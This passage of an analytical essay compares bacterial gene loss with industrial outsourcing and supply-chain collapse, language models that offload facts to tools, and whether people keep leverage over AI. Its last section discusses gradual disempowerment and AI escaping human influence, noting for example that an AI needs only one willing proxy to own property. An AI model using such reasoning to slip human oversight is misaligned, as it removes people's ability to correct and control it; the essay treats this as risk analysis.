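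Both decisions were sensible, but the machinists have left and nobody in the firm is learning new methods. If the suppliers later raise their prices to £210 million, the firm can't go back to making the parts for £200 million until it has rebuilt the workshop and trained people to run it.

*Outsourcing and industrial decline* (Hamel, Bettis and Bradley, 1992) linked outsourcing to the decline of manufacturers. Decline can also lead to outsourcing, since some firms moved production to outside suppliers after they had become uncompetitive.

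Fine and Whitney (1996) point out in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* that many products are too complex for any one company to have all the necessary knowledge, so some dependence is unavoidable. Companies can still choose whom to depend on, and for which skills. A firm that buys a part but still knows how to design and test it can probably change suppliers more easily than one that no longer understands the part.

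### How outsourcing differs from gene loss

Outsourcing resembles gene loss in that a firm saves resources but comes to depend on its suppliers, and its unused skills decay. Outsourcing one function can also make it more worthwhile to outsource the next, just as a further gene loss can be more worthwhile for bacteria that have already reduced their need for iron.

However, suppliers charge for what they provide, so the function need not be leaky. A supplier can also gain by producing more when its customers need more, whereas the bacteria that fed vitamin B12 to the dependent alga did not increase their output when the alga ran short. Contracts also give customers some protection by setting delivery dates and penalties, but they cannot restore production after a factory burns down.

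Managers can also foresee trouble and turn down a saving that would leave the firm exposed, whereas natural selection favours whatever works now. The prospect of depending on a supplier can even lead a firm to gain an ability. *Make or Buy Decisions and Investments in New Process Technology* found that when suppliers' assets were more specialised, buyers were more likely to invest in new production methods of their own, which then let them produce for less than the supplier charged.

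Firms can buy back lost skills by hiring engineers, licensing designs or taking over a supplier. Some manufacturers have reversed their outsourcing after losing skills. This takes time and money, but unlike an organism that has lost a gene, a firm doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation.

### The Aisin fire

Early on 1 February 1997, a fire at a plant owned by the Japanese parts maker Aisin Seiki destroyed the production lines for a small brake valve used by Toyota. The valve controls rear-brake pressure to help prevent skidding. For *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) interviewed managers at six of the companies involved to reconstruct what happened next.

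Aisin was a department of Toyota until 1949, when Toyota made it a separate company. By 1997 the plant was making 32,500 valves a day and was the only source of them for nearly all Toyota's vehicles. Each valve cost 770 to 1,400 yen, less than a thousandth of Toyota's revenue from an average vehicle. Toyota had been adding second suppliers for other parts to guard against accidents, but Aisin's record on cost, quality and delivery made it hard to replace.

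Toyota also used just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers fit them, so it had only two or three days' stock. On Monday 3 February it announced it was closing 20 of its 30 assembly lines, and on Tuesday and Wednesday almost all its plants were idle. The first plants reopened on Thursday and the rest on Friday. Output was close to normal by 10 February and reached the planned 15,500 vehicles a day a week later.

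Among the other carmakers that used the valve, Mitsubishi had about two days' stock and had to stop some lines. Isuzu had five days' stock and Suzuki had 34, and neither had to stop, though both could also switch to models with other valves.

Toyota's plants reopened long before Aisin recovered. Sixty-two firms answered Aisin's call for help, and about 70 eventually made valves. Another 150 or so helped indirectly, including 70 makers of machine tools. Most of the firms making valves had never produced one, and Brother Industries, which made sewing machines, had never made a car part. Aisin sent drawings and materials but could give little advice, because its experience was with the special-purpose machines that the fire had damaged. The other firms had to work out how to make the valve on general-purpose machines.

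Koritsu Sangyo, a 320-employee supplier to Aisin, finished the first prototype on the Monday and began volume production the next day. Denso, a much larger parts maker, sent some of its other work to outside firms to free about 40 machines. Its engineers solved many of the early problems, and Aisin passed the solutions on to the other firms. One workshop with six employees made its own drills. In mid-February, Aisin itself was still making less than a tenth of the valves, and it did not return to nearly full supply until the end of March.

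Toyota made some of the valves in a workshop that normally built prototypes. It had not been making this valve, but it and its suppliers had kept general skills in machining and solving production problems, which is probably the main reason the recovery took days and not months. A microbe that has lost a pathway rarely has a general ability like this to fall back on.

The helpers started work without agreeing on payment. Many were losing money every day that Toyota's plants stayed closed, and refusing to help could have harmed their future business. Aisin later repaid their direct expenses. Toyota gave its immediate suppliers a sum equal to 1 per cent of their sales to Toyota from January to March, more than 15 billion yen altogether.

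The circumstances were unusually favourable because the valve was a mature product with little secret technology and the firms had worked together for years. A supplier of a more advanced part might be much harder to replace.

### The Nexperia dispute

Political conflict can stop supplies even when every factory is intact. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is one of the world's largest suppliers of chips for cars and industry. It made wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, in Europe and sent many to Dongguan in China for assembly and testing. The Dongguan plant had accounted for about 70 per cent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

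In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the management of the chipmaker Nexperia. China then blocked exports from Dongguan, and Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* (Chaiyaporn, 2025) reported in early November that shipments from China were about to restart, which eased fears of a wider shortage.

But the two halves of the company did not return to their old arrangement. Yicai Global reported that the Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China by September 2026. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes the unit's accelerating separation from the European factories. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain that disrupted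 its business (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

Nexperia's future is undecided. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing the company will look for investors interested in a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes Nexperia as "totally oversubscribed" because suppliers are moving capacity to AI data centres. Carmakers may therefore struggle to find replacements if the dispute interrupts supplies again.

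The two halves had depended on each other much as cross-feeding microbes do. One sent wafers, and the other sent back finished chips. Unlike a yeast cell, the Chinese unit could look for another partner, and it found one within about a year. Its recovery did not restore the old partnership and may have harmed the other half.

### How far the 2011 earthquake spread

The Great East Japan Earthquake of March 2011 allowed economists to measure how disruption travels between firms. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used records of suppliers and customers for about half of all Japanese firms. They compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms whose links were more distant. Over the following year, sales growth fell by these amounts:

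| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Their customers | 3.8 |
| Their suppliers | 3.1 |
| Their customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Their suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The more distant firms probably lost some sales too, so the comparison may understate the damage.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated the full effect at 0.47 points. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the area, the estimate fell to 0.21. If the model is right, more than half of the national loss came through those links.

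Some inputs are much harder to replace than others. *Networks and Economic Fragility* (Elliott and Golub, 2022) reviews a study by Barrot and Sauvagnat of natural disasters in the United States. Customers lost the most sales when the damaged supplier made parts specially for them. Their other suppliers then lost sales too, presumably because a manufacturer missing one essential part has no use for the rest.

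### A model of sudden collapse

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) presents a model centred on firms' need for all their inputs at once. Each firm needs m different inputs made to its requirements, and it has n possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability x, called the link's strength. Links can fail because of late deliveries, misunderstandings or a lack of credit.

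Let r be the share of firms able to produce. A particular supplier delivers only if it can produce and the link works, which has a probability of xr. All n suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ. A firm needs at least one working supplier for every input, so in a long supply chain

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

If several values of r satisfy the equation, the largest applies. The formula closely resembles the earlier one for cross-feeding communities, except that links fail here instead of species.

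With five inputs and four possible suppliers for each, the results are:

| Link strength, x | Share of firms able to produce, r |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% |
| 0.68 | 86% |
| 0.675 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 |

The threshold is about 0.678. Just above it, 82 per cent of firms can still produce, but just below it each layer of suppliers is less reliable than the one before, and failures build up until no firm can produce.

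The drop to zero assumes an endless chain. At a link strength of 0.65, 77 per cent of firms could still produce if specially made inputs went back only five steps. With ten steps the share would be 24 per cent, and with eleven, 3 per cent. Real chains can be that long. Elliott and Golub report that Toyota has traced its supplies through ten levels and identified 400,000 items, though many may be standard goods that it could buy elsewhere.

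Supply chains are much less fragile when firms buy standard goods. In an earlier version of the paper, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) consider firms that can choose among suppliers already known to be producing. The r inside the formula then drops out, and lowering x from 0.70 to 0.65 reduces the share of working firms only from 96 to 93 per cent. The sudden collapse also disappears if each firm needs only one specially made input.

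In the model, supply networks withstand isolated failures, such as a single fire, but can collapse when something slightly weakens links everywhere, such as a credit shortage or an epidemic. The limited losses after the 2011 earthquake are therefore a weak test of the model, because the direct damage was regional. The model assumes that firms cannot form new links during a crisis, whereas Aisin found dozens of new producers within days. It probably exaggerates the danger for simple parts and for firms that can improvise.

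### Why firms keep too little in reserve

Spare stock, second suppliers and idle machines cost money even when nothing goes wrong. After the Aisin fire, none of the companies that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed planned to abandon just-in-time production. A car had more than 30,000 parts, and keeping a reserve of each would have been too expensive.

A reserve can also be worth its price to the whole network but not to the firm that pays for it. Suppose spare capacity costs a firm £10 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of a stoppage from 4 to 1 per cent. A stoppage would cost the firm £200 million and its customers and suppliers another £300 million. The capacity would reduce the firm's own losses by an average of £6 million a year, so the firm doesn't buy it, although it would reduce the whole network's losses by £15 million.

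Competition does give firms a reason to invest in reliable links, because a firm that keeps working while its rivals are idle can take their sales. But in Elliott and colleagues' model, firms still invest too little. A firm whose suppliers are already dependable also has less reason to strengthen its links, since it needs only one working supplier for each input.

Under a range of conditions, these choices leave the network right at the threshold for collapse. If business is profitable, new firms enter, competition reduces profits and firms spend less on their links. This can continue until the network reaches the threshold. Selection similarly removes the surplus in a microbial community. A planner choosing for the whole network would never stop at the threshold, because spending a little more on links there would make the network far safer. Subsidies may not move the network far from the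 threshold, because in the model they allow more firms to produce but hardly strengthen the links.

Firms may also not know where they are vulnerable. Elliott and Golub describe a large semiconductor company that needed 100 executives and more than a year to identify its suppliers three and four levels back. Toyota began mapping its supply chain after the 2011 earthquake, and the map seems to have helped it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

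The ability to improvise can partly replace spare stock. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that just-in-time production helped build this ability, because small stocks expose problems quickly and force suppliers to practise solving them. Unconfirmed reports after the fire suggested that Toyota would keep buying almost all its brake valves from Aisin. Toyota also kept video recordings of the emergency methods in case it had to make the valves again.

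## Language models that rely on tools and external memory

In tool offloading, a language model relies on an outside program or database instead of doing a task or storing facts itself. A model that fails when its tool is removed may never have learned the ability, may have learned it and then got worse at it through further training, or may still have it but not use it. Experiments with small models show that developers can keep a model from learning facts by giving it a database instead. There is much less evidence that training with tools erases skills a model already has.

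### How a lookup replaces memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to calculate how probable each next token is. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token more probable. This process also stores facts in the parameters, since a model can complete "Napoleon was born in" correctly only if its parameters somehow encode the answer. Earlier research suggests that most facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, which occur throughout the model. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) describes a way to construct such layers directly, with chosen facts stored roughly as compactly as in trained layers.

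A model that can query a database doesn't have to recall the facts stored there. Suppose a user asks where an invented person, Thierry de Sienne, was born. The model writes a marker that opens a query, then a request for de Sienne's birthplace. A separate program runs the query and inserts the result, "Germany", into the text. The model then only has to copy the result into its answer. It still needs parameters to understand the question and write the query, but none to store the birthplace.

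Tools can replace calculation in the same way. The model writes a short program, another program runs it, and the output goes back into the text. *T1* (2025) proves that a model trained to check sums must memorise a great deal about its training examples if it works alone, but need not memorise anything about them if it can use a tool to check the sums.

Early systems mostly added to a model's memory without replacing it. REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022) gave models retrieved documents during training. Retrieval-augmented generation, also from 2020, added relevant passages to the model's input. Toolformer (2023) trained a model to call tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, point out that most retrieval methods leave the facts in the model's parameters largely intact, so a model that loses its documents can still use those facts.

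### How many parameters a fact takes

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, calculated the least number of parameters, P, that a model needs to memorise facts about N people:

P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

Here Vₐ is the number of possible values for attribute a, such as birthplace, and b is the number of bits that each parameter can hold. Each person the team invented had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing these four facts takes about 31 bits per person. Earlier studies suggest that language models hold about 2 bits per parameter, so memorising the facts about a million such people would take nearly 16 million parameters, or about four parameters per fact. The team also proved that a model of fixed size can retrieve the facts about any number of people from a database, as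 long as the list of attributes stays the same.

To test this, the researchers trained tiny models and looked for the smallest that could recall 95 per cent of the facts. Models without a database needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact, while the size needed with a database stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Below that number, models with a database still memorised the answers and did badly on databases they had not seen. Access to a tool therefore didn't by itself stop a model from memorising, and models switched to looking facts up only when there were many to remember.

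Houliston and colleagues then taught up to 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at choosing plausible endings for sentences. Learning to look the facts up left this ability almost unchanged, so in this case using the tool preserved an unrelated skill. However, models that looked facts up answered more slowly because they had to write a query first.

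### Models trained not to memorise

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, went further and used a training method that discourages models from memorising certain facts. They used GPT-4o to mark facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on these examples to mark facts throughout a large collection of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. The training text contained the database queries and their answers, but the team left the answers out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The models therefore learned to look up a fact and use it, but were not directly trained to predict it.

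In the 2026 version, when Feldman and colleagues' model produces the lookup marker, a program uses the model's internal state at that point, instead of a written query, to search about 240 million pieces of text and inserts the closest match.

Both teams also trained ordinary models of the same size on the same text and tested their own models with the store disabled. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. In T-REx, a model completes factual statements. FactScore measures the share of correct claims in biographies the model writes. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz, and PopQA concentrates on little-known subjects.

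| Model and test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters: T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| The same model: FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters: T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| The same model: FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| The same model: TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| The same model: PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

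The drop in a model's score after it loses the store measures how much it relied on the store. Measuring how much it had failed to learn requires comparing its score without the store to an ordinary model's. On TriviaQA, the 360-million-parameter model's score fell by 25 points, but ended only 1.5 points below that of an ordinary model, which also answered few questions correctly. On T-REx, it ended 19 points below. When Feldman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on much more text, the gap on TriviaQA grew to 9.4 points because the ordinary model learned more.

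These results are good evidence that the models never learned many of the facts. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that the loss on the masked answers stayed high throughout training, whereas it fell quickly in a model trained in the usual way. But some of the drop may come from how the researchers disabled the store. Feldman and colleagues blocked the lookup marker, so their model had to continue without a marker where its training text would have had one. FactScore is an exception, because their model did better without the store than the ordinary model did. My guess is that it may have made fewer or vaguer claims.

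The models did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding, so it seems they mainly failed to learn facts. They are far smaller than today's leading models, and it is uncertain how much a large model trained this way would still memorise.

An outside store can also consist of parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of 160 million parameters with a bank of 4.6 billion parameters. For each question, the system fetches 18 million parameters on a related topic and adds them to the model, which then performs about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. In a test on the atomic numbers of chemical elements, adding such a memory to a larger model raised its accuracy on the least-mentioned elements from 17 to 83 per cent. The developer can keep the bank on the same device as the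 model, so a model that needs a separate store doesn't necessarily depend on another supplier.

### Skills weakened by further training

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest fall in an existing ability. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which already reasoned well in words, on worked solutions that used the programming language Python. The model's unaided accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 54.3 to 34.1 per cent.

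However, the model may not have forgotten any mathematics. Without Python, it still wrote programs, made up their outputs and continued until it reached the length limit. This happened in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with none before the training. If all of those attempts counted as wrong, the model was right in about 61 per cent of the attempts it finished, which is higher than its original score. The problems it finished were probably easier, so this doesn't prove that the skill was intact, but the habit of writing programs it couldn't run could explain much of the fall in its score.

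Adding solutions written without tools to the training examples raised unaided accuracy to 49.0 per cent. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5 per cent on BeyondAIME without Python and 71.3 per cent with it, whereas the original model scored no lower without Python. The trained model still did better unaided than the original on four of five mathematics tests, and a 30-billion-parameter version did at least as well on all five. A model can therefore come to rely more on a tool without losing any of its unaided ability, unlike an auxotroph, which does worse than its ancestor when it lacks the nutrient it cannot make.

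Other studies found little or no harm from training with tools. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports no loss on six general test sets, though such tests may not measure the skill that the tool replaces. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) compared two agents that reason about images. One used a zoom tool early in training and then largely stopped, while the other could never use it. The first scored 1.1 points higher, a difference so small that it is only weak evidence that practice with the tool helped.

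### Abilities that remain but go unused

A model can also do worse because a tool is available, with no change to its parameters. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions that they could answer without help. They answered 98.2 per cent of them without a tool, but only 63.5 per cent with a tool they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of trials. This is the most direct demonstration that a model can keep an ability without using it, since removing the tool brings the answers back without any training.

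The effect of removing tools can also depend on the agent program, the software that manages a model's instructions and tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Qwen and Kimi models on mathematics and science questions in two such programs. Removing the tools lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons with the first program and raised it in three of four with the second. With the second program, a Kimi model got 116 of 120 attempts right without tools and 104 with them. The researchers removed some instructions along with the tools, so either change could have caused the difference.

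Tools can also make a model's reasoning worse while raising its accuracy, so a test that checks only answers would not detect the decline. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found that a tool for running code raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' reasoning became less coherent the more they used the tool.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when it loses a tool, even if using the tool hasn't weakened its skills. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let two Qwen3 models run code for one step of a long task, then disabled code execution for the next. Their accuracy on that step was between 0 and 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing. The models may never have been able to do such a late step without the tool.

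One way to tell an unused ability from a missing one is to measure how much training restores it. *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an ability a model already has takes far less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes takes only a single example. If Cheng and colleagues' first model regained its mathematics scores after training on a few examples without tools, the skill was probably still there. A model that had never learned a set of facts would need training on all of them. The difference is similar to that between the B12-dependent algae that could recover and the primates that can't make vitamin C.

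Developers can also train a model to use a tool only when it needs one. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Ask* by training a model to estimate its chance of success at each stage of a task. On questions it could answer from memory, their 7-billion-parameter model used tools 53 per cent less often than a model trained by an earlier method and was 9.8 points more accurate. The model can still use tools, so this is more like turning a gene down than losing it.

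### Weighing the saving against tool failures

The Black Queen quantities B and C can describe a model if both refer to the same result, such as correct answers per unit of computation. Suppose a model has 400 million parameters and uses 80 million of them to memorise 10 million facts. A model that looks these facts up in a database needs only 320 million. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the saving, B, is 0.20. If writing queries makes each answer 10 per cent longer, the computation per answer rises to the equivalent of 352 million parameters, and B falls to 0.12.

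Suppose also that the two models are equally accurate while the database works, and that half of the correct answers depend on it. If the database fails 5 per cent of the time, the second model loses 2.5 per cent of its correct answers, so C is 0.025. Offloading is then worthwhile, because the second model gives about 11 per cent more correct answers than the ordinary one for the same computation. This advantage disappears if the database fails more than 24 per cent of the time. If the database shuts down for good, C rises to 0.5, and the second model gives 43 per cent fewer correct answers than the ordinary one for the same computation.

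Counting answers is misleading where errors are dangerous. If a developer gives each lost answer ten times the weight the calculation assumes, a 5 per cent failure rate gives a C of 0.25, which is more than the saving.

The experiments provide some real values for C when the store fails completely. Compared with an ordinary model, Zhao and colleagues' model lost 26 per cent of its T-REx score, and Feldman and colleagues' lost 41 per cent. The experiments are less informative about B, because the models compared were the same size and the benefit appeared as higher accuracy. With its database, Zhao and colleagues' model scored 31.9 on FactScore, close to the 34.0 of Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The two models had different training data, so this comparison only roughly indicates how many parameters a database could save.

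### Engineered and evolved loss

The limited-memory models are more like bacteria with a gene deleted in the lab than like mutants that arose and spread on their own. Developers chose which facts to leave out and changed the training accordingly. The researchers didn't have models compete to test whether those that had dropped a function would displace the others. Businesses may prefer smaller models because they use less computation, and that preference could act somewhat like selection, but people would still choose which models to build and keep.

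Cheng and colleagues' first model became worse at solving problems without tools as an unintended side effect, which is more like evolved loss. But the model stayed the same size, so the decline came from learning new habits rather than from saving parameters. Adding problems solved without tools kept the skill in use, much as occasional shortages can preserve a gene that cells seldom need. Developers, like managers, can do this before a supply fails, whereas natural selection cannot.

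A developer can also keep a copy of the old model and go back to it if a tool disappears. This needs only suitable software and computers, so it is far easier than restoring valine synthesis in mammalian cells. The old model's facts will go out of date, though, and it may lack abilities the newer model has gained.

A database also doesn't compete with the models that use it. It isn't put at a disadvantage when more models stop memorising its contents, so the frequency dependence that protects the last helpers in a bacterial population is missing. Every model could rely on the same database for the same facts, and one failure would then affect them all. The closer biological comparison is with vitamin C from food, but a database is much easier to replace than a food supply because its owner can copy it. *KARLA* (2026) describes a model trained to query a knowledge base that the user already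 has. Such a user could keep a spare copy and depend on the knowledge base completely with little risk of losing access to its contents.

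## Whether AI's need for human-supplied functions gives people lasting leverage

AI systems still rely on people for many things. Some of these people, such as the technicians who repair a data centre and the customers who pay for its services, can't be copied as a database can. But supplying something that another party needs doesn't automatically give the supplier leverage, the power to influence that party by being able to withhold it. Animals have depended on plants for amino acids for hundreds of millions of years, and plants have gained no influence over them.

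At present, people's leverage would usually be over the company or government that runs an AI system. A company needs customers, staff and the protection of the courts. A future system that acted on its own goals might need much less, perhaps only chips, electricity and repairs. People could therefore have strong leverage over AI companies but little over such a system.

### What people supply

The leverage people get from supplying a function depends on whether AI systems can do without it, whether machines could take it over, whether people could act together to withhold it, and whether withholding it would harm people or AI systems more. The answers in the table are rough judgements for late 2026.

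| Function | Essential? | Could machines replace people? | Could people withhold it together? | Who would suffer more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, but existing chips last for years | Partly, though factories still need many specialists | Yes, because few companies make the best ones | AI companies, though other industries need chips too |
| Electricity | Yes, immediately | Largely, except for building and repair | Yes, at a single site | AI companies, or everybody if the whole grid stops |
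| Repair | Yes, within weeks or months | Not yet reliably | With difficulty, because each site needs few technicians | AI companies |
| Other physical work | Mainly for expansion | In some simple factory tasks | With difficulty, because many people can do it | Often the workers, who lose their wages |
| Legal standing | Only while courts and police enforce the law | No, but lawmakers could grant it to AI systems | Yes, through legislation | AI companies |
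| Money | Yes, to buy everything else | Partly, if AI-run firms trade with each other | With difficulty, because a boycott needs millions of people | AI companies at first |
| Fresh data | For new events and private knowledge | Partly, with sensors and machine-checked problems | With difficulty, because so much is public | Possibly publishers as much as AI companies |
| Judgement of results | For open-ended work | Yes, where a program can check the answer | Mostly within one company or profession | Both |

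A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, but a shortage of chips takes much longer to have an effect. If a tenth of a company's working chips failed each year and it couldn't buy more, it would still have 73 per cent of them after three years and 59 per cent after five. Withholding chips therefore mainly prevents growth, and the company has years to find another source.

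The number of people who would have to agree to withhold a function also varies widely. Suppose a data centre needs 50 technicians and 1,000 people nearby have the skills. At least 951 of them would have to refuse the work to leave the site short, and the owner could tempt some back with higher pay. By contrast, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so one government can block their sale, as the Dutch government has done for China. Control over a sole supplier gives a few companies and governments strong leverage, but not people in general.

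AI systems' lack of legal standing protects people less than it seems to. An AI system can't currently own property or sign a contract in its own name, but it needs only one willing person or company to do so on its behalf.

### How far machines can already replace people

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents, programs that carry out computing work with little supervision, finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions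 that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

OpenAI itself maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

People's leverage depends less on AI agents' average success rate than on whether a whole project can run without people. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. Agents that complete each step unaided 46 per cent of the time would finish about one project in 2,400. At 90 per cent per step they would finish 35 per cent of projects, and at 99 per cent they would finish 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that agents get only one attempt at each step, but it shows how people could remain essential while machines take over most of the work, and then quickly stop being essential.

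*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple model with a similar pattern, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Growing demand for human work is therefore not good evidence that people's leverage will last.

Judging results may remain a human task for longer where no program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In programming, Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the next bottleneck now that AI produces code so quickly. But a company in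 a hurry can skip the review, so reviewers have leverage only if the company needs their approval or would suffer from the mistakes they catch.

Robots are also starting to do factory work. Google DeepMind tested its latest robot-control model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers, in the order the production line needed. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it made or how long they took. If 96 per cent is the rate for each part, the robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time.

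The technology outlet 智东西 reports results for other tasks in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026). The model closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, whereas the earlier model had always failed at both. Repairing a data centre is probably harder, because faults vary and a clumsy repair can cause another fault. The results show that robots can't yet replace technicians, but robots are improving too quickly to assume this will last.

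### Whether people must be useful to keep influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, strikes would do less damage, and people would have less income to spend on companies or withhold from them. Governments could get their revenue from AI profits and might have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen even if AI systems didn't seek power, because competition would push firms and governments to replace people.

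The researchers compare this with rentier states, which rely largely on outside income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil made it rich, which shows that good institutions can survive a large outside income. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their work, so it doesn't show that good institutions can survive when the state no longer needs its people.

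A more general reply, based on history, is that usefulness and power often don't go together. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, yet used violence to stop them from withholding it. Retired people do little paid work, but they have pensions and considerable political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensions are safe only while governments depend on voters and on officials who respect election results. Even so, these cases show that power depends on organisation and law as well as usefulness.

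*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair because people who lose their jobs can still vote and protest, and could slow the process long before they became powerless. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such resistance. No society has yet been through this, so there is little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

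Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection should apply to AI systems themselves, because they differ from one another, new systems inherit features from old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Traits that increase AI's influence at people's expense could then spread even if nobody wants them to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of AI systems helping people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, which would give people a better product but less control over it.

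People choose which AI systems to build and keep, but this protects them only if buyers or laws reward controllability. Human choice arguably makes the process more like dog breeding, which has made dogs more obedient, than like evolution in the wild. But developers compete, and one that rejects a profitable but less controllable system may lose business to another that accepts it.

The Black Queen condition suggests another reply, which is that selection doesn't favour independence for its own sake. A company that replaces technicians with more expensive robots puts itself at a disadvantage. If technicians cost £10 million a year and robots would cost £12 million, the company keeps the technicians. But if a strike would cost it £60 million, the robots become cheaper once the yearly risk of a strike exceeds 3.3 per cent. People can therefore lose leverage by threatening to use it. After Nexperia's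 European factories stopped sending wafers to China, the company's Chinese unit found other suppliers within about a year.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Such delays give people time to adapt, but they don't always give them leverage. A regulator can demand changes before approving a drug, but a hospital that is merely slow to adopt new software isn't demanding anything. Kapoor and colleagues also don't want to preserve every delay, and would look for ways to make the trials faster.

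*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not something like a separate species. If that is right, Hendrycks's comparison of AI with evolving organisms is misleading. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold, because it requires only that machines become a cheaper substitute for people. They also think that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that don't, which would reduce some of the delays in adopting AI.

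### Law and ownership

Even if AI doesn't need people, they might keep influence over it by owning the companies, chips and land it uses, just as a retired shareholder can vote on how a company is run without working for it. Governments could also tax AI profits and give everyone a share.

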